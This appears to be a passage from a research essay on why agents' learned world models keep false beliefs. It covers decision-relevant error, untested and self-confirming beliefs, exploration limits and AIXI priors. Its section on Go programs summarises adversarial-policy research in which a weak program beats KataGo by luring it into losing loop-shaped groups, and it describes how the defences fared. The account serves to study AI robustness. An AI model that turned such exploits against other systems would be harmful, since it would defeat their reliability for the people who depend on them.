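| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

Even the perfect model has some total error, because no model can predict where the jumping object will land. The second and last models have almost the same total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. The third has 12 times the total error of the last, yet it led to plans as good as the perfect model's. Across all 48 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.32 with total error and −0.98 with decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that more error always went with less success.

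The irrelevant noise could not have done any harm, because the planner judged each imagined state by its exact value, which depends only on the six relevant numbers. Wang and colleagues prove this and acknowledge that, by definition, decisions depend only on decision-relevant facts. The experiment adds a measure of how little one may learn about an agent's choices from its overall accuracy. A planner that needlessly took the colour into account could do worse because of errors about it.

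The error in the fourth row is nearly idle. The planner rounds positions to the nearest cell, so an error of a tenth of a cell rarely changes anything. Although the agent's position is the most relevant fact in its world, the last few bits of it are almost useless, like the forager's surplus bits. These bits matter more when the planner looks further ahead, because small errors accumulate along the imagined path. Such errors did no harm when it looked one step ahead but did some when it looked four steps ahead. Noise on the irrelevant numbers was harmless at every depth.

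Wang and colleagues also gave the agent a second task with two possible goals. The colour indicated which goal was active, and stepping on the other ended the attempt with a penalty. They compared a model with noise on the colour to one with equally strong noise on the switch. Both succeeded 97 per cent of the time on the first task. On the second, the model with noise on the switch stayed at 97 per cent, while the model with noise on the colour fell to 82 per cent. With noise on the colour, the agent walked into the wrong goal in 35 of 240 attempts and ran out of time in 8.

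This is the closest the experiment comes to varying the breadth of a goal. An agent that had to do both tasks would need seven of the twelve numbers in a complete model, leaving five idle instead of six. But each agent had only one task at a time, and both tasks had the same time limit. The experiment therefore shows that relevance depends on the task, but doesn't test how a broader or longer-range goal affects a model.

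The second task also reveals a weakness in the measure. Wang and colleagues put the two goals at different distances from the door so that the colour would affect the value of a state. If the distances had been equal, an agent standing in the doorway would still have needed the colour to know which way to turn, but the measure would have given the colour no weight there because the agent's prospects would have been equally good with either colour. The measure can also count a fact as relevant when it affects how well the agent can do but not what it should do.

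The results were less clear when Wang and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the grid world. Neither kind of error reliably ranked the seven versions they compared. Separately, a network trained on 12,000 random moves had small errors on every number, but the agent that used it never reached the goal. Random movement seldom leads to the key, so the network had few examples of the agent picking it up and didn't predict that the key would let the agent through the door. This one false belief made the goal seem unreachable but barely raised the average error over all moves.

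Another network was trained only on the six relevant numbers. It had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven, but the agent using it succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a network trained in the same way on all twelve. Wang and colleagues found that its imagined paths drifted away from anything in its training data. This is probably because each prediction becomes the input for the next, so nonsense about the colour or the wandering object can spoil the following prediction of the agent's position. Facts that are irrelevant in the world may therefore still affect a particular network's useful predictions, and training the network to ignore them can do more harm than leaving them in.

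### Prediction accuracy and what planners do with it

Researchers who study agents that plan with learned models call the gap between accurate prediction and good decisions "objective mismatch". In the survey and position paper *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that recent work on AI systems that generate video has run into the same problem. A system can produce convincing pictures of the future but still be a poor guide to what a robot should do. They conclude that a model's accuracy must be judged relative to a stated set of policies and outcomes.

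Rare errors can become important when a planner searches for the action that its model rates highest, because the search tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic. Suppose an agent has 100 options. Ninety-nine are worth 5 and the model values them correctly, but the last is worth nothing and the model values it at 50. The average error is only 0.5, yet the agent picks the worst option every time. An agent with a broad goal may have far more options, and so more chances of finding an error like this. Such errors affect what the agent does, and they are exposed when the outcome is worse than the agent expected.

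A system with a narrow enough job can avoid some of these errors by not predicting the world. The model that Lee and colleagues trained to choose between two programs, without predicting how either would run, also worked well inside three agents that write machine-learning programs. It cut the agents' average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, and their average scores rose or stayed within 0.01 of what they had been. A weaker chooser, which was right about 56 per cent of pairs, lowered the scores of all three. Lee and colleagues did not test what else the agents would need to predict if they had broader goals.

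### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trains the same system on few goals and on many and then measures the errors in its world model. Berke and colleagues varied the number of goals, but in simulated evolution and with only two percepts. Richens and colleagues found more accurate models in agents that could handle deeper goals, but those agents had also trained on longer records, which could explain both the accuracy and the ability to handle deeper goals.

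A proper test would need a world whose structure the experimenters know completely. When Wang and colleagues estimated relevance from data instead of from the exact solution, 39 to 42 per cent of the estimated weight fell on irrelevant numbers. Suppose the world has 100 features that change independently. Each goal depends on 4 features drawn at random from a pool of 80, and no goal depends on the other 20. The experimenters would train copies of one network that differ only in their number of goals. The next table shows the average share of features that none of an agent's goals would depend on.

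| Number of goals | Features that no goal uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 20% |

These figures follow from the design, but it is an open question whether the trained model's error on each feature would fall once some goal used it, and what would happen to its error on the 20 features that no goal ever uses. A network that learns to predict everything it sees might be accurate about all 100 features even with one goal, while a network that learns only from its rewards might learn almost nothing about those 20.

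Experiments would have to vary the time horizon separately, for example by running the same goals for 20, 200 or 2,000 steps and including some features whose effects appear only after several hundred. Another group of agents would need a single unlimited goal, such as collecting as much of something as possible, because results for agents that serve many goals on demand may not apply to them.

The experiment would also need to control for experience, because an agent with more goals will usually travel more widely and could end up with a better model for that reason alone. Half of the agents could learn from identical records while the other half explored for themselves. If broad goals improved the model only among the agents that explored, the improvement would come from what those agents had seen rather than what they needed to know.

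Finally, for each feature, the experimenters would have to measure how far the model's prediction is from the truth, and whether replacing the agent's belief about that feature with a false one changes its actions in any situation in the test world. The second measurement identifies idle beliefs, and the first shows whether those are the beliefs that stay wrong. A small version should need little computing time, since all of Wang and colleagues' experiments took less than two hours on a single Apple M2 processor.

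## Relevant beliefs that are never tested

Even if every belief an agent held bore on its actions, some of those beliefs could stay false forever, because a choice can depend on a belief without testing it. Sometimes the belief keeps the agent from testing it. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Experience checks the belief | Experience never checks the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bears on action | The driver thinks the bridge is open, drives to it and finds a barrier | The driver thinks the back road is slow, so she never takes it |
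| Idle | The driver has the wrong figure for Jupiter's moons, and a radio quiz happens to give the right one | The driver has an opinion about what is happening now in a galaxy 40 billion light years away |

An untested belief bears on an agent's actions, but the agent's experience never checks it. One example is the driver's belief that the back road is slow. The belief bears on her actions because she would take the road if she thought it was fast. Her mistake lasts because it makes the road seem worse than it is, so she avoids it. If she wrongly thought the road was fast, she would take it and soon find out.

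When an agent's goal becomes more open-ended, a belief that never affected its actions can start to affect them without being tested. The share of beliefs that have no effect on its actions then falls, but the agent has just as many errors as before, and some of them now do harm.

### An agent that rightly gives up

An agent can leave a false belief untested without making any mistake in its reasoning. Suppose it chooses at every step between a safe option, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one, which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The probability that the risky option gives 1 is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent starts out thinking these equally likely. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the same reward one step earlier.

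A failure is four times as likely if the chance of success is 0.2 as if it is 0.8, so one failure lowers the agent's credence in 0.8 from 50 to 20 per cent, and a second lowers it to about 6 per cent. After one failure, the next try has an expected payoff of only 0.32, but the agent should still try again because of what it may learn. Carrying on is worth about 0.11 more than giving up.

After two failures, the agent should take the safe option. Another try would have an expected payoff of 0.24, which is 0.26 less than the safe option. Even if this one try would reveal the truth for certain, there is only a 6 per cent chance that the agent would then gain 0.3 at every later step. With discounting, those steps count for 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 in total, so the expected gain is about 0.16, which is less than the 0.26 lost by trying.

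Taking the safe option gives the agent no evidence about the risky one, so its credence stays at 6 per cent permanently. If the risky option is better, there is a 4 per cent chance that the agent's first two tries both fail and it abandons the option. Including longer runs, such as a success followed by three failures, the chance that it abandons the option is about 6 per cent.

A more patient agent tries for longer:

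| Discount factor | Gives up when failures outnumber successes by | Chance of abandoning a good option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1 in 64 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.9999 | 7 | 1 in 16,384 |

With any fixed discount factor below 1, the agent still eventually gives up, because its possible gain from later steps is bounded while its credence can fall arbitrarily close to zero. In this example, more patient agents make the error less often, which favours agents with long-range goals.

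Economists call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied it to a seller who has a limited set of prices to choose from and doesn't know how demand depends on price. He showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth. Other people can make learning harder. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, a buyer may turn down a price to influence later ones, and the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful.

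### Self-confirming beliefs

Beliefs about what other agents would do can last in the same way. Suppose a paperclip maximiser leaves a certain moon alone because it wrongly thinks that a neighbouring agent would attack if it mined there. Each year without an attack is what the maximiser expected, so it keeps the false belief and forgoes the paperclips it could have made from the moon.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) formalizes this situation. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play this way. A player's beliefs about what would happen if someone played differently can be false, and however often the players repeat the game, they never see anything that contradicts those beliefs.

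Fudenberg and Levine later called such false beliefs "superstitions" in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009). They also trace the Lucas critique to these beliefs. The critique is the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in past data may break down when a government changes its policy to exploit it. A superstition that makes a new policy look attractive leads the government to try it and be disappointed, but one that makes the policy look dangerous can last indefinitely.

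Better reasoning doesn't remove the problem. AIXI is an idealised learner with unlimited computing power. It starts with some credence in every world that a computer program could produce, and updates on everything it sees. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that its starting credences can lock it into almost any behaviour. They give it what they call a dogmatic prior, which assigns high credence to a world that looks normal until the agent breaks some arbitrary rule, and then gives it no reward ever again.

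Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent's credence in this punishing world is 10/11. It then expects an average reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from breaking the rule. So it keeps to the rule as long as it expects an average reward above 0.1 from doing so, even if it could get 0.9 by breaking it. Its observations never change this credence, because the punishing world and the normal one produce the same observations as long as it obeys. The agent learns to predict the results of what it does accurately, but may stay wrong about everything else.

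Leike and Hutter illustrate the damage with an agent that has to predict a string of binary digits. If its rule gets every third digit right and the rest wrong, the agent follows the rule and does worse than someone tossing a coin. But they point out that an agent that looks only one step ahead does learn to predict the digits, since no threat of endless punishment can deter it. A long horizon therefore doesn't always help. It gave the agent with two options more reason to experiment, but here it allows the threat of punishment to deter the agent.

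### The limits of exploration

One remedy is to make the agent try things even when it doesn't think them worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true. After two failures, an agent that picked a new hypothesis at each step would choose the risky option about one time in 17. It would keep trying the option and would eventually find out if it was good.

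Some agents need no push to test their beliefs. Leike and Hutter note an exception to their result when an agent can always get back to where it was and its horizon grows without limit. Such an agent comes to act as well as possible by doing what looks best by its own credences. In the example with two options, a credence of 6 per cent is too low for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 to try again, but an agent with a factor of 0.99 gives up only at 2 per cent, so an agent that grew more patient would return to an option it had abandoned.

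The exception fits an agent with an open-ended goal quite well, but some mistakes in our world are irreversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what happens to a thorough explorer in such a world. In any world that a computer could simulate, their agents eventually act as well as anyone could from the position they have reached.

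To meet this standard, an agent must go on trying everything. If it gave something up for good, it would fall short in some computable world that looks just like the real one until the agent tries that thing once more, and then gives the highest reward for ever. (The proof assumes that the real world offers no near-perfect reward for ever, since an agent that had found one could safely stop looking.) But if some course of action has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent that meets the standard is certain to end up either destroyed or unable to reach the danger any more, which they count as being incapacitated.

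One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for an agent like AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too high. They also give an example that involves no danger. One action gives half the maximum reward, and another gives no reward until some unknown time and the maximum from then on, if that time ever comes. If the second action still gives no reward at step 100, their agent puts the probability that it ever will at only 1 in 103, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the agent should never try that action again.

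An agent can also leave exploration to someone else. Cohen and colleagues design an agent that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn enough from watching. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided its horizon is bounded. Exploration is then about as safe as the mentor, but the agent may keep false beliefs about anything the mentor never tries.

Most of these guarantees reveal little about agents that look very far ahead. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more, and proves that the agent meets the demanding standard if its horizon is bounded. The paper leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can meet that standard.

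### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, made an error of this kind even though it was built only to play Go. It learned by playing millions of games against itself. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and KataGo badly misjudged whether groups that form a closed loop were safe from capture.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found the error by training a second program solely to beat KataGo, with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

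The attacking program plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a loop of stones and then capturing the loop. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the loop. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games.

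KataGo's belief that a looped group is safe bears directly on its goal of winning at Go. The belief went uncorrected because KataGo seldom met such groups in training. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the attacks, KataGo's developer explains that self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well but produces too few loops for the program to learn from. In an earlier discussion, *Go has been un-solved*, a commenter estimates that a simple, wrong way of judging such fights would give the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

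Training results can even support an error. If neither side in a self-play game has learned to punish a mistake, the side that made it may still win, and the program learns that its position was good. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) looks for this in simpler games, where positions can be judged perfectly. It counts positions that are lost for a player who goes on to win, and concludes that self-play sometimes trains a program on misleading results. This is close to a self-confirming equilibrium in which both players share the same false belief.

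Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share (initially 0.08 per cent) of its training games from positions with loops. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the repaired KataGo, and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the later repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They also tried two of their own, alternating nine rounds of attack and defence and building a Go program on a different kind of neural network. For each version, the table shows how often an attack trained against it won.

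| Version | Search steps per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on loops, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on more loops, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made new attacks harder to find and less likely to win. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one attack takes little computing power. But the defence didn't work against loops of a slightly different shape, which human players find no harder to handle. An undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

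Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without loops, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take one back because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo receives information about this rule as an input, but according to its developer, the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes, probably because the rule almost never matters. These are some of the few positions where it decides the game. A fact can therefore bear on a very capable agent's goal without affecting what the agent does, contrary to the step in the argument for a shrinking idle share that relies on competence.

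### Outcomes that come late and only once

A Go program gets a clear result within a few hundred moves and can then play again. An agent with a long-range goal often has neither advantage. Suppose the paperclip maximiser sends a probe at nearly the speed of light to a star 10,000 light years away. The first report comes back after about 20,000 years. If the maximiser launches one probe a year, it will have sent about 20,000 before it learns whether the first one worked, and all of them could have a flaw that takes millennia to appear.

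Some of the agent's most important choices will come only once. If it has to decide whether to spread in all directions immediately or first build strong defences at home, it will see how its chosen plan turns out but not how the other would have gone. And if it wrongly believes that an experiment is safe, the experiment may expose the error only by destroying the agent.

A long-range goal therefore gives the agent more reason to run any quick and safe test, since it has longer to use what it learns, but it also makes the agent depend on beliefs that no such test can settle. Lu and colleagues, who proved that an imperfect agent can't be reliable at every task, similarly warn that a gap in an agent's abilities may go unnoticed until a long plan needs the missing ability.

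### How far indirect feedback reaches

One reply is that the agent can test its beliefs without waiting for the final outcome. It can fly a probe to a nearby star, heat parts in an oven to make them age faster, or simulate the whole journey. Such tests work well for many engineering questions, and they probably remove most of the errors that would otherwise last for millennia.

But repeating a test doesn't remove a fault in it. Suppose the maximiser thinks a design is equally likely to be good or bad. It has a quick test, which it thinks has a 90 per cent chance of always being right and a 10 per cent chance of passing every design. If the design passes once, the maximiser's credence that it is good rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91 per cent. After a thousand passes it is still about 91 per cent, since a faulty test would have given the same results. A different kind of test could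 raise it further, but only if it didn't share the fault.

A simulation can also only work out the consequences of what its designers put into it. Even a perfect simulation may not expose a false belief. KataGo played a huge number of practice games under the exact rules of Go, but they didn't expose the error because they rarely led to the positions where it mattered. An agent that knew where its beliefs were doubtful could start simulations there, but KataGo was confident about its loops.

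Another reply is that an agent forms most of its beliefs by one general method, so testing the method in some areas improves its beliefs in others. Suppose the maximiser makes 1,000 short-term forecasts, each with 99 per cent confidence, and only 900 come true. It has a reason to be less confident about its long-term forecasts too. Likewise, if it learns the laws of metallurgy from machines it uses every day, the same laws will help it predict how a probe will hold up over 10,000 years.

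This reply works only to the extent that the untested area resembles the tested ones. An agent can learn from a record of its past forecasts how often it goes wrong, but not which of its present beliefs are false, and mistakes may be more common in forecasts about the distant future. KataGo's great skill in ordinary positions also didn't carry over to loops, though this is weaker evidence about agents that reason explicitly from general rules. A human beginner can learn to judge a loop from a short explanation, and an agent that could do the same might correct many beliefs it had never tested.

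Even an ideal reasoner can't use evidence to choose between hypotheses that predict the same observations, and has to rely on how plausible they were to begin with. This is often enough to deal with strange possibilities. Leike and Hutter regard the starting credences that trap AIXI as unnatural, and an agent that favoured simple laws would presumably give little credence to a world that punishes one arbitrary act for ever. But a slow back road is an ordinary possibility. If nobody has timed the road and no map shows its speed, the driver has to take it to find out.
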